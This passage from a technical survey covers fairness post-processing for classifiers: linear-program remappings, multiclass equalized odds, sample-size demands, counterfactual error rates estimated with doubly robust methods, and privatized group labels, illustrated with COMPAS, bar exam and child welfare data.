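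One held-out split may mislead if a group is small. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeated an audit over 20 random splits of the COMPAS data and of census income data. For one small group, the gap in selection rates exceeded a fixed limit of 0.1 in about half of the splits. Using intervals that accounted for the group's size led to the same conclusion in every split. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) suggests testing such intervals by checking whether a 95% region computed from one round of cross-validation contains the results of repeated rounds.

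The bootstrap can show how much the remapping depends on the sample. The bank draws a new sample of the same size from its records with replacement, recomputes the rates and shares, and solves the program again, perhaps 1,000 times. With four unknowns, this takes little computing time. A narrow spread in the mixing probabilities is reassuring, while a wide one suggests near-parallel edges and two separate clusters suggest a tie. Near 6/23, for example, some solutions would be the mixed rule and the others would refuse everybody. IBM's code would not reveal this, because its objective ignores the share of people who would repay. The spread is a warning sign, not an exact confidence interval, because the conditions for the bootstrap fail in the cases the bank is trying to detect.

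When the spread is wide, some people's loans also depend on sampling error. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that fairness corrections can increase this arbitrariness while the accuracy and fairness figures look good, and they propose combining several models to make predictions more consistent. A bank can similarly average the mixing probabilities over its bootstrap solutions. Loss and group rates are linear in these probabilities, so the averaged remapping's loss equals the solutions' average loss, and its unfairness is at most their average unfairness.

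The bank can also replace exact equality with a small tolerance. For the already fair classifier, a tolerance of 0.05 would leave every decision unchanged in both samples above. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) similarly replaces exact equality with a penalty on violations. In its setting, this penalty and limits on the unknowns together prevent unstable solutions and ensure that small errors in the estimated probabilities change the minimum only proportionately.

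A tolerance can divide a large jump into smaller ones, but it does not remove ties. The table lists the best rule's true positive rates in the worked example.

| Share who would repay | Exact equality, both groups | Tolerance 0.05, group 0 | Tolerance 0.05, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Under exact equality, the true positive rate drops from 0.66 to 0 at a single point. With the tolerance, it falls in steps at shares of about 38%, 26% and 21%, none larger than 0.31. A bank close to one of these points could still lose a large part of its good borrowers, possibly half or more, because of a small error in the estimated share.

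## Classifiers with many outputs: more unknowns and thinner data

Many classifiers have more than two outputs, such as a risk tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 or a medical model that sorts patients into grades of severity. The program that corrects such a classifier is still linear, and a solver needs very little time for it. The difficulty is getting enough data, because the number of rates to estimate grows roughly with the square of the number of outputs.

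### The program for k outputs

Suppose a classifier has k outputs and the population has G groups. The remapping needs a k-by-k table of mixing probabilities for each group. Let Mₐ(j | i) be the chance that a member of group a with base output i receives the new output j, and let Bₐ(i | y) be the rate of base output i in the cell with group a and true outcome y. The new rate of output j in that cell is

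Nₐ(j | y) = Σᵢ Bₐ(i | y) Mₐ(j | i)

With two outputs, Mₐ(1 | 1) and Mₐ(1 | 0) are the earlier uₐ and vₐ. If ℓ(j, y) is the loss from giving output j to someone whose true outcome is y, the program for equalized odds is to minimise

Σ ℓ(j, y) × P(Y = y, A = a) × Nₐ(j | y), summed over a, y and j

subject to

- Mₐ(j | i) ≥ 0 and Σⱼ Mₐ(j | i) = 1 for every group a and base output i
- Nₐ(j | y) = Nₐ′(j | y) for every output j, outcome y and two groups a and a′

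The program always has a solution, because giving everybody a uniformly random output meets both conditions. (Some methods use the classifier's full vector of scores for each person instead of a single output, which leads to a different program.)

The table shows how the problem grows with the number of outputs, assuming two groups and as many true outcomes as outputs. The joint frequencies are the shares of the population with each combination of group, true outcome and base output.

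| Outputs (k) | Free mixing probabilities | Free base rates | Joint frequencies | People needed for an average error of at most 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 11,250 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 31,250 |
| 10 | 180 | 180 | 200 | 125,000 |

The last column extends the earlier argument for yes-or-no outputs, where remapping never increased the error in a rate. With k outputs, the error in any new rate is at most half the sum of the absolute errors in that cell's base rates. The error in a remapping's accuracy is at most half the sum of the absolute errors in the joint frequencies. If the sample contains an average of s people per joint frequency, the expected value of this second bound is at most 1/(2√s), so 625 people per frequency keep the expected error to at most 0.02. The same figure applies to the rates within any one cell when the cells are equal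 in size, but a rare cell requires a larger total sample.

More outputs also allow more lotteries. With two groups and k outputs, there are k(k − 1) fairness equations. Each combination of group and base output needs at least one non-zero mixing probability, and a corner solution has at most one extra for each equation. With two outputs there are two equations, which gives the earlier limit of two lotteries. With three outputs there are six equations and six combinations, so the remapping may randomize for all of them.

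### Unfairness as a ratio

Morgan and Pass (2018), in *Achieving Fair Treatment in Algorithmic Classification*, correct a classifier with any finite number of outputs, using only a sample of people's groups, true outcomes and base outputs. They limit the ratio between two groups' rates rather than the difference. Among people with the same true outcome, the rate at which one group receives any given output may be at most e^ε times the other group's, so ε = 0.1 allows one rate to be about 10.5% higher than the other.

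They justify the ratio with the example of a classifier that selects people for weapons searches. Suppose it selects a random 1% of minorities and nobody else. The groups' search rates differ by only 0.01, which most tolerances would allow, but the ratio is infinite.

Small rates are common when there are many outputs. Morgan and Pass use records of 5,278 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS tool scored from 1 to 10. Among people who did not reoffend, 5.7% of black defendants and 1.7% of white defendants scored 9. The ratio of these rates, 3.3 (ε = 1.21), is the largest in the data, although the rates differ by only 4 percentage points. The largest difference is 18.5 points, for a score of 1, where the ratio is about 2.

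A limit on ratios also holds when later decisions combine outputs. Suppose the rates at which two groups receive each score may differ by up to 0.05, and a court then treats the top five scores as high risk. The groups' rates of high-risk labels could differ by 0.25. But if each of the five rates is at most 1.1 times the other group's rate, the same is true of their sum. Morgan and Pass prove that the ratio limit holds after any further processing that ignores group membership.

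The constraint remains linear because e^ε is a fixed number that multiplies one group's rate. However, the largest ratio often comes from the rarest output, which makes it hard to estimate precisely. The 1.7% rate is based on 21 white defendants, and a 95% interval for the ratio is about 2.1 to 5.4.

### Random noise and the eighth power

Ratios of small rates are also hard to estimate. If an output has a true rate of 0.1% in one cell but nobody in the sample receives it, the empirical program treats the rate as zero and cannot control the true ratio. Morgan and Pass therefore add a little random noise after solving the program.

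1. They estimate the cell shares, the base rates and the loss from sample frequencies.
2. They solve the linear program with these frequencies and a ratio tolerance of ε²/4, much stricter than the final target of ε.
3. With probability 2εk/3, they ignore the solution and give the person a uniformly random output.

The third step gives every output a rate of at least 2ε/3 in every cell. With rates that large, a difference of ε²/3 between groups changes the ratio by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε/2), which is within e^ε. The rates therefore have to be accurate to within an amount proportional to ε². Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ensuring fairness takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. Limiting differences between rates, rather than their ratios, takes only about 1/α² samples, as in Woodworth and colleagues' test, because it does not involve dividing by a small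 rate.

Morgan and Pass also prove that the result is nearly as accurate as the best exactly fair remapping. The proof follows a chain of four remappings.

- The output of step 3 differs from the output of step 2 with probability at most 2εk/3, so its loss is at most that much higher.
- The output of step 2 has the lowest sample loss in the feasible region. Its true loss is therefore close to or below that of any other remapping in the region.
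- A slightly noisy copy of the best fair remapping lies in that region.
- The noisy copy differs from the best fair remapping with probability at most ε²k/4.

The third link requires the extra samples. The noisy copy must satisfy the sample constraints, whose tolerance is only ε²/4, and its noise guarantees only that its rates are at least ε²/4. Keeping the ratio of such small rates within that tolerance requires estimates accurate to within an amount proportional to ε⁴, which takes about 1/ε⁸ samples. For ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 times as many as 1/ε⁴.

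The eighth power is an artifact of the proof. A ratio limit on the sample still holds after step 3 adds its noise, so the program in step 2 could use a tolerance of ε/2. The copy of the best fair remapping could then have noise of order ε as well, and about 1/ε⁴ samples would suffice for both guarantees. Even that figure relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events.

The constants make the theorem impractical. With two groups of the sizes in the COMPAS data, the bound for fairness alone requires about 5 billion people to guarantee ε = 0.1 with 95% probability. The constant depends on the smaller group's share of the population. It probably should also depend on how common each true outcome is, because the proof compares rates after multiplying them by the outcomes' shares.

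The noise can also be large. At ε = 0.1, it replaces 13% of a yes-or-no classifier's decisions with random choices, but 67% of the decisions of a classifier with ten outputs. The limit on excess loss is roughly kε for k outputs, which is 1 for ten outputs and so too large to be informative. Morgan and Pass point out that the noise is unnecessary when no rate is very small, and they leave it out of their experiment.

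### Ten scores, 5,278 defendants

The COMPAS program has 180 free unknowns and 480 inequalities, and an ordinary laptop solved it almost instantly. Morgan and Pass tried three objectives. The first was accuracy, which treats scores of 1 to 4 as predicting no new offence, scores of 7 to 10 as predicting a new offence, and scores of 5 and 6 as half of each. The others were the share of defendants who keep their original score and the average change in score. Each column below comes from a separate set of solutions.

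| Ratio tolerance (ε) | Accuracy | Defendants who keep their score | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 65.4% | 96.6% | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 64.9% | 89.9% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 64.4% | 87.0% | 0.59 |

Exact fairness lowers accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. Under this objective the solutions act like thresholds on the score, much like Hardt and colleagues' correction, because there are only two true outcomes.

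The third objective gives a more unusual remapping. It leaves most black defendants' scores unchanged and typically raises white defendants' scores by one to three points. But it also lowers the score to 1 for 26% of the black defendants who originally scored 8. Morgan and Pass attribute this to the small data set.

The fairness constraint is probably also responsible. Among black defendants, a score of 1 was 3.7 times as common for people who did not reoffend as for people who did. Among white defendants the ratio was 2.4, the highest for any score. Exact fairness requires the new 1s to have the same ratio in both groups, so the program has to mix some people who are more likely to reoffend into the black group's 1s. The gap between the two ratios is nearly three standard errors, so a larger sample would probably lead to the same kind of mixing, though perhaps with people from a different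 score.

Morgan and Pass measured the results on the same people they used to fit the program. They argue that the findings also apply to COMPAS scores in general, but the sample is too small for exact fairness to carry over. In the remapping just described, the rate of 10s among people who did not reoffend is based on about 31 white and 36 black defendants. The ratio of the two rates has a standard error of about 24%, so a remapping with ε = 0 on the sample could easily have ε of 0.2 or more in the population.

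### Criteria for many classes

Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, tested this kind of correction on people outside the fitting sample. They use the program above, but with differences instead of ratios, and their outputs and true outcomes take the same set of values. Given the group and base output, the new output is always independent of the true outcome, because the remapping uses only the group and base output. Putzel and Lee instead describe this independence as an assumption that fails when the base classifier is weak.

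Applying equalized odds to more than two classes requires choosing a definition. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) describes this extension as an open challenge with no accepted definition. Putzel and Lee compare four criteria.

- Term-by-term equalized odds requires every new rate Nₐ(j | y) to match across groups. They recommend it when some mistakes are worse than others. If a tool predicts when someone will reoffend, for example, predicting three years when the truth is one year is worse than when the truth is two.
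- Classwise equalized odds requires two rates to match for each class, the share of its members whom the classifier detects and the share of everyone else whom it wrongly puts in the class.
- Equality of opportunity requires only the detection rates to match. It may be enough when every outcome is good, such as a place at college with or without a scholarship.
- Demographic parity requires each class to have the same share of every group.

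Enforcing fewer constraints also reduces computation. Xian and colleagues enforced only equal true positive rates when classifying biographies into many classes, because most of the unfairness was in those rates.

Putzel and Lee also compare two objectives. The unweighted one counts mistakes, while the weighted one divides each mistake by its cell's share of the data, which is equivalent to maximising the average detection rate over all cells.

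### The synthetic study

Putzel and Lee generated 117 data sets, each with 1,000 people and three classes. They varied the number and sizes of the groups, the rarity of the classes, and how much better the base classifier worked for the majority. They made eight corrections per data set, one for each combination of objective and criterion, for a total of 936. They ran regressions to separate the effects of these choices on the percentage change in accuracy and in average detection rate.

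The base classifier's bias had the largest effect. With three groups, severe bias lowered accuracy by 15 to 18 points more than mild bias did. Having two rare classes lowered the average detection rate by 18 points but raised accuracy by 7, because a classifier can ignore rare classes with little loss of accuracy. The weighted objective lowered accuracy by 11 points and raised the average detection rate by 12. In 30% of cases, the unweighted objective produced a remapping that left at least one class unpredicted, compared with 0.2% for the weighted objective. The same problem arose in the earlier example of the bank near the tie, where lending to nobody minimised mistakes.

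With three groups, corrections under the term-by-term criterion lost about 8 points less accuracy than corrections under the classwise criterion. This is surprising, since Putzel and Lee present the classwise criterion as the more relaxed version of equalized odds because it lets a group trade one type of mistake for another.

A hidden condition may explain this. For each class c, let J꜀ be the detection rate minus the rate of wrongly putting other people in the class. The shares of the new outputs add up to 1 in every group. When both rates match across two groups, this implies that

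Σ꜀ (share of class c in one group − its share in the other) × J꜀ = 0

The condition has no effect if the groups' class shares are identical, but any difference makes it a real constraint. Putzel and Lee did not vary the class shares by group, but the shares in samples of 1,000 people would seldom match exactly. Sampling error can therefore add a constraint that does not exist in the population when exact equality is required. With three classes and three groups, slightly different shares generally force J꜀ to be equal for all classes, so the remapping has to give up accuracy on the classes that are easiest to detect. With two groups there is only one such condition, and the term-by-term advantage was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

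### Results on new people

Putzel and Lee also used four real data sets. Bar records whether law graduates passed the bar exam the first time, the second time or not at all, and the groups are white and non-white. Parkinsons sorts voice recordings into three levels of impairment, Cannabis sorts people into three classes by how recently they used the drug, and Obesity has five weight classes. The groups in Parkinsons and Obesity are men and women. For each data set, Putzel and Lee trained a random forest and corrected it with the weighted objective and the term-by-term criterion. They first fitted and measured the correction on all the records. Then they fitted it on 80% of the records and applied it to the other 20%, rotating until every record had been in the 20%.

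In the table, disparity is the average gap between groups over all the new rates, and "per frequency" is the size of the fitting sample (80% of the data) divided by the number of joint frequencies (18 or 50).

| Data set | Records | Per frequency | Original accuracy | Corrected, same people | Corrected, new people | Disparity before | Disparity after, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
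| Bar | 22,406 | 996 | 88% | 88% | 83% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Parkinsons | 5,875 | 261 | 93% | 91% | 82% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cannabis | 1,885 | 84 | 74% | 71% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Obesity | 1,490 | 24 | 78% | 73% | 41% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

On the people used for fitting, disparity fell to zero in all four data sets and accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points. On new people, only Bar became fairer. Accuracy was lower on new people than on those used for fitting by 5 points for Bar, 9 for Parkinsons, 10 for Cannabis and 32 for Obesity. This gap grew as the number of records per estimated frequency shrank.

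The size of the starting disparity also matters. The Bar classifier had the largest gap to remove and the most data to estimate it with. The other three started with gaps of only 0.04 to 0.07, and the correction replaced them with estimation errors of a similar size or larger. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where the yes-or-no classifier was already fair.

But thin data cannot explain the whole loss of accuracy. By the formula 1/(2√s), sampling error in the frequencies should lower accuracy on average by no more than 1.6 points for Bar, 3.1 for Parkinsons, 5.5 for Cannabis and 10.2 for Obesity. The actual drops are roughly two to three times as large. Another possible cause is that the five parts of each data set differed systematically, as they would if the records were sorted by class.

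Putzel and Lee conclude that the method is unlikely to work on small data sets with many classes and groups, and they call for research on how many samples it needs. Based on their results, they also argue that post-processing can achieve fairness with many classes as long as the joint frequencies are known or a large sample approximates them well, which qualifies a claim by Hossain and colleagues that it cannot. Holistic AI's documentation for its software version, *Linear Program Method for Multiclass*, describes solving the program on the entire data set. A user who measures disparity on the same data will therefore see zeros, as in the first test.

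### One utility in place of many rates

Another way to deal with many rates is to constrain average utility instead. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* lets the designer define a utility, η, for each person, which can depend on the new output and on the person's features, true outcome and group. A remapping is fair if the average utility in the two groups differs by at most a tolerance.

The program remains linear however complicated the utility is, because the remapping still uses only the group and the base output. The average utility in group a is

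Σᵢ Σⱼ cₐ(i, j) Mₐ(j | i), where cₐ(i, j) = P(Ŷ = i | A = a) × E[η(j, X, Y, a) | Ŷ = i, A = a]

and X stands for the person's features. The coefficient cₐ(i, j) is an average over people, so it is a fixed number once the designer has chosen the utility. Standard criteria are special cases with several utilities at once. For demographic parity, there is one utility for each output, equal to 1 if the person receives that output and 0 otherwise.

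The main example is a simulated lender. Men and women are equally likely to qualify for a loan, but women ask for $550,000 on average and men ask for $500,000. If the lender approves half of each group, women receive about $25,000 more per applicant. Equalized odds leaves the gap at $25,384, with an accuracy of about 79.5%. With the loan amount as the utility, the program closes the gap and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point from the original 83.3%.

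To close it, the lender has to approve men about 10% more often than women who are just as likely to qualify. In the paper, equal funding counts as the fairer result, but a woman whom the lender refuses for this reason could reasonably disagree. The choice of utility can hide such consequences. In another example, on census income data, the utility is 100 if the classifier predicts high income and 0 otherwise, minus the person's weekly working hours. The remapping cannot change anyone's hours, so the constraint only sets the gap between the groups' rates of high-income predictions. If one group works 5 hours more per week on average, its rate has to be 5 percentage points higher.

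With many outputs, a single utility has an advantage over equalized odds. It adds one fairness constraint instead of k(k − 1) equations, so a corner solution randomizes for at most one combination of group and base output.

The number of coefficients to estimate still grows with k², and the paper's sample-size estimate is too optimistic. According to the paper, 10,596 people per group are enough to estimate every coefficient of a binary program to within 0.02 with 99% probability, under any of the standard criteria. But for equalized odds, the utility divides by the share of each true outcome in the group. If that share is 5%, the same formula requires over 4 million people per group, although much of the increase comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality. The errors also add up over the base outputs, so with ten outputs a group's average utility can be off by ten times the error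 in a single coefficient.

The paper's experiments fitted the program on about 7,800 people in total, fewer than its formula requires for a single group. Results on the test data were mostly close to those on the fitting sample, but on a mortgage-risk data set, no method reached the smallest utility gap on the test data.

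## Outcomes or group labels that are partly hidden

In every case so far, the sample recorded each person's group, true outcome and base output, so a larger sample brought the estimated rates closer to the true ones. When the outcome or group is partly hidden, the sample frequencies converge to the wrong values as the sample grows. The best remapping still solves a linear program, but the program's coefficients need correcting first.

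### Students who passed because they had a tutor

Many risk scores inform decisions meant to prevent the predicted outcome. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the example of a school district that wants a score to identify students who need a tutor. The district's records show who failed, but not which of the tutored students who passed would have failed without a tutor, so a score fitted to these records treats all of them as low risk.

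In the example, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without a tutor. Before the district introduces the score, 60% of the minority students who need a tutor have one, compared with 40% of the majority students who need one. The score satisfies equalized odds for the recorded outcomes because, in both groups, it flags 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those who passed.

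Suppose tutoring always works. Of 1,000 minority students, 400 would fail without a tutor. Tutors help 240 of them pass, so the records for these 400 show 160 failures and 240 passes. The score flags 80% of those who failed and 10% of those who passed, for a total of 152 students, or 38% of those who need help. The same calculation for the majority group gives 52%.

| Share of failures that tutoring prevents | Minority students in need whom the score flags | Majority students in need whom the score flags |
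|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 59% | 66% |
| 100% | 38% | 52% |

As tutoring becomes more effective, the score identifies fewer of the students who need it. The drop is larger in the minority group because more of its students had tutors. If the district then gives tutors to exactly the students the score flags, minority students in need are worse off than under the old system whenever tutoring prevents more than about half of the failures.

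### Counterfactual equalized odds

Mishler and colleagues judge the score by Y⁰, the outcome a person would have without the intervention. The counterfactual false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who would do well without help. The counterfactual false negative rate is the share not flagged among those who would do badly. Counterfactual equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups:

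P(Ỹ = 1 | A = 0, Y⁰ = y) = P(Ỹ = 1 | A = 1, Y⁰ = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

Coston and colleagues had already argued for counterfactual versions of the standard criteria, but left open how to satisfy them. These criteria concern what would happen under a given decision, whereas other researchers ask what would have happened if the person had been of a different race. Mishler and colleagues think that question is inappropriate when, for example, a child welfare worker must decide whether a child is in danger.

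Fair scores do not guarantee fair decisions. If a score satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, decisions based on it do too, provided that decision makers use only the score and other information that is unrelated to the score and the group among people with the same Y⁰. Mishler and colleagues cite some evidence that judges put little faith in recidivism scores. If so, correcting the score would have little effect on their decisions.

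The remapping has the same four mixing probabilities as before, with u for people whom the score flags and v for people whom it does not. Let Fₐ and Mₐ be the score's counterfactual false positive and false negative rates in group a. The new rates are

F̃ₐ = Fₐ uₐ + (1 − Fₐ) vₐ and M̃ₐ = (1 − Mₐ)(1 − uₐ) + Mₐ (1 − vₐ)

If a false alarm costs c and a missed case costs d, the program is to minimise

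Σₐ (bₐ₁ uₐ + bₐ₀ vₐ), where bₐₛ = c × P(Y⁰ = 0, A = a, Ŷ = s) − d × P(Y⁰ = 1, A = a, Ŷ = s)

subject to

- |F̃₀ − F̃₁| ≤ α₊
- |M̃₀ − M̃₁| ≤ α₋
- 0 ≤ uₐ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ vₐ ≤ 1 for both groups

The separate tolerances let a district be stricter about missed cases than about false alarms. With α₋ = 0 and α₊ = 1, the program imposes only equal opportunity, because outcome 1 here means the person needs help.

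### Estimating an outcome that nobody observed

Every coefficient in this program depends on averages of Y⁰ over people who share a group and a base output. We observe Y⁰ only for people who received no intervention, and they are not typical, because teachers give tutors to the students they worry about. Mishler and colleagues therefore replace each person's Y⁰ with an estimate, in three steps.

1. An outcome model, fitted to people without the intervention, predicts the outcome from the group, the base output and other features. Its prediction for a person is m.
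2. A treatment model predicts the chance that a person receives the intervention, q, from the same information.
3. The estimate combines the two models with the recorded outcome Y, where D is 1 for people who received the intervention and 0 for everyone else:

φ = m + (1 − D)/(1 − q) × (Y − m)

For a student with a tutor, the second term is zero and φ is the prediction. For a student without one, φ adds the model's error, Y − m, divided by 1 − q. The division enlarges the error because the student also stands in for similar students who had tutors.

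Suppose 60 of 100 similar students had a tutor. Half of the 100 would fail without one, and 20 of the 40 without a tutor did fail. An outcome model that is too crude predicts a failure rate of 0.30, or 12 failures among those 40 students, which is 8 too few. Dividing 8 by 0.40, the share of students without a tutor, gives a correction of 20 for the whole group. Adding this to the 30 failures predicted for all 100 students gives the correct total of 50.

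| Outcome model's failure rate (truth 0.50) | Treatment model's chance of a tutor (truth 0.60) | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The estimate is right if either model is right, a property called double robustness. When both are wrong, its error depends on the product of their errors. In the last row, the outcome model is off by 0.20 and the treatment model's estimate of the chance of having no tutor is twice the true value, so the final estimate is off by half of 0.20, or 0.10.

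Averaging then gives the coefficients. For example, the estimated false positive rate of group a is the sum of 1 − φ over its flagged members, divided by the sum of 1 − φ over all its members. Mishler and colleagues fit the two models on one part of the data and average over another, then swap the parts and combine the results. Without the split, a flexible model could fit the noise in the same outcomes used to correct it.

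### Assumptions and convergence

The method needs three assumptions about the world.

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision the person received, and nobody's decision affects anybody else's outcome. Tutored students who help their friends would violate this.
- Positivity: everybody had some chance of receiving no intervention. If q is 0.99, one untreated person stands in for a hundred people, and the estimate becomes very noisy.
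- Ignorability: among people with the same group, base output and features, the decision is unrelated to Y⁰. If teachers notice trouble at home that the features leave out, this fails.

The data cannot confirm ignorability. Mishler and colleagues argue that it is more plausible when most decisions are based on the existing score, because the models take that score into account.

They prove that excess loss and excess unfairness shrink at least as fast as the errors in the coefficients. Those errors shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n or at the rate of the product of the two models' errors, whichever is slower. The theorem assumes that both models eventually approach the truth. Flexible learning methods can often reach errors of about n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 people. The product of two such errors is 0.01, about the same as the sampling error in an average over 10,000 people. An estimate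 that used only the outcome model would be off by about 0.1.

These rates do not apply to the mixing probabilities, which can still change sharply when solutions are nearly tied. Mishler and colleagues regard this as harmless because they care about how the remapping performs, but people who receive different decisions as a result may disagree.

Once the remapping is fixed, a district can estimate its loss and gaps in the same way on a held-out sample. If the product of the model errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, these estimates are approximately normal in large samples, and no other estimator of this general kind has a smaller variance. The district can therefore compute ordinary confidence intervals for the loss and gaps.

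### Simulated students, defendants and child welfare calls

Mishler and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each of six sample sizes from 100 to 20,000, with errors of about n^(−1/4) in both models and tolerances of 0.10 and 0.20. Loss and excess unfairness approached their targets at the 1/√n rate with doubly robust coefficients, and more slowly with coefficients from the outcome model alone.

In a second simulation, the most accurate possible score had gaps of about 0.23 in false positives and 0.40 in false negatives. Requiring exact fairness raised the loss from 0.24 to 0.34. Mishler and colleagues do not consider this increase substantial, although it means about 40% more mistakes.

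They also used the COMPAS records of the 5,278 defendants in Broward County whose ten scores Morgan and Pass corrected. This time a score of 5 or more counted as high risk, and the intervention was detention for more than three days after arrest, which applied to 1,633 people. With both tolerances at 0.05, the estimated rates on held-out defendants were as follows.

| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
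|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, among those who would not reoffend if released | 43% | 39% | 24% | 42% |
| Low risk, among those who would reoffend if released | 30% | 36% | 53% | 41% |

The gap in false positives fell from 19 points to 3, and the gap in false negatives from 23 points to 5. (The published summary seems to swap these two rows.) The error rate rose from 36% to 39%. The remapping lowered 9% of black defendants' high-risk scores and raised 23% of white defendants' low-risk scores. Most of the harm fell on white defendants who would not reoffend, as their chance of a high-risk label nearly doubled.

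The 95% intervals for the corrected gaps extend 7 or 8 points in each direction, so either gap could exceed the limit of 5. The only features were gender, age, prior crimes and the degree of the charge, so ignorability is doubtful. Mishler and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration and draw no firm conclusions about COMPAS.

Their third data set contains over 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The intervention is an investigation, and the outcome is another call about the child within six months. They removed about 20% of the calls because an investigation was almost certain (estimated chance above 0.99), which would have violated positivity. There was no existing score, so they trained one, and it was already nearly fair. With tolerances of 0.01, the program left it almost unchanged when false alarms and missed cases had about the same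 weight. The best rule flagged almost nobody when a false alarm had more than 1.5 times the weight of a missed case, and everybody when a missed case had more than twice the weight of a false alarm. The same two extremes occurred in the earlier bank example.

When there is no existing score, as here, they recommend training a fair predictor in one stage. Kim, Kennedy and Zubizarreta (2023) do this in *Doubly Robust Counterfactual Classification*. They fit a counterfactual classifier under flexible constraints, which makes the program nonlinear, and derive the estimator's large-sample distribution.

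*An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) extends the error rates to combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together, and points out that the doubly robust estimates can fall below 0 or above 1. For example, if m is 0.3, q is 0.9 and an untreated person does well, φ is 0.3 − 3 = −2.7. Such values average out in a large cell but may not in a small one, and the linear program has no constraint that keeps impossible rates out of its coefficients.

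*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) criticises counterfactual equalized odds itself rather than the estimator. It proves that for almost every population, no policy that satisfies this criterion is Pareto efficient, so some other policy would do better on one of the decision maker's goals without doing worse on the rest. The result concerns exact equality, so allowing a positive tolerance weakens the objection but does not resolve it.

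### Recovering rates from randomised group labels

A group label can be hidden for legal reasons or because people want to keep it private. Credit card companies that may not ask about race still have to show that their decisions do not discriminate, as Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, point out. They propose that each person release a deliberately unreliable label, using randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. With two groups, the label is true with probability

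π = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise names the other group. The privacy level ε limits how much a label reveals, because any label is at most e^ε times as likely to come from a member of one group as from a member of the other. This is local differential privacy, under which the bank never holds the true label at all. A smaller ε means more privacy.

With ε set to about 1.1, three-quarters of the first bank's group labels are true. Of the applicants who would repay, 400 are in group 0 and 200 are in group 1, so on average 0.75 × 400 + 0.25 × 200 = 350 of them report group 0.

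| Applicants who would repay | Truly in group 0 | Truly in group 1 | Report group 0 | Report group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 200 | 350 | 250 |
| Approved | 320 | 140 | 275 | 185 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

A bank that takes the reports at face value sees a gap of less than 0.05 instead of 0.10. But it knows how often labels are false, so it can undo the mixing. Each reported count is a known mixture of two true counts, which gives two equations with two unknowns. Their solution is

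true count in group 0 = 1.5 × (count reporting group 0) − 0.5 × (count reporting group 1)

and the same with the groups exchanged. For all applicants who would repay, this gives 1.5 × 350 − 0.5 × 250 = 400, and for the approved ones 1.5 × 275 − 0.5 × 185 = 320. The rate is therefore 0.80, as it should be. With more than two groups, the bank inverts a larger matrix.

The calculation requires that the base classifier ignore the reported label. Otherwise, people in the same group would have different approval rates depending on their reports, and the mixture would no longer be known. Under this condition, Mozannar and colleagues prove that a classifier has equal rates across true groups if and only if it has equal rates across reported groups. When the rates differ, the gap between reported groups is smaller than the gap between true groups.

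### Deciding with an unreliable label

The remapping also needs a group for each new applicant, and the bank has only the report. If it approves people by report, a member of group 0 whom the base classifier approves gets u₀ three-quarters of the time and u₁ the rest of the time. Their actual chance of approval is

0.75 u₀ + 0.25 u₁

and a member of group 1 gets 0.25 u₀ + 0.75 u₁. The v probabilities mix in the same way. These chances are still linear in the unknowns, so Mozannar and colleagues put them into the equalized odds program, together with the recovered rates, and solve for the probabilities to attach to each reported group.

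The table applies this to the earlier worked example for equalized odds, assuming the bank knows the population rates for the labels it has.

| Labels for fitting | Labels for deciding | True gap in FPR | True gap in TPR | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 0.20 | 0.25 | 23.8% |
| True | True | 0 | 0 | 28.7% |
| Reported, at face value | True | 0.09 | 0.11 | 26.5% |
| Reported, at face value | Reported | 0.13 | 0.17 | 26.5% |
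| Reported, rates recovered | Reported | 0 | 0 | 32.0% |

In the fourth row, the bank runs the ordinary program on the reported groups and applies the result to them. An audit by reported group would find no gap, but about two-thirds of the original gap between the true groups remains.

The last row removes the true gap, but its error rate is 32.0% instead of 28.7%. More data would not lower the error rate, because a bank that sees only the reports is limited in how differently it can treat the two groups. Among people with the same base output, neither group's chance of approval or refusal can be more than three times the other's. The ideal remapping breaks this limit because it keeps all of group 0's approvals and cancels 22.5% of group 1's.

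### What privacy costs in people

Mozannar and colleagues adapt the two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues, training on one half of the data and correcting on the other. With G groups and probability at least 1 − δ, the final unfairness is at most

√(ln(64/δ) / (2n)) × 8 G C² / (smallest cell share)², where C = (G − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1)

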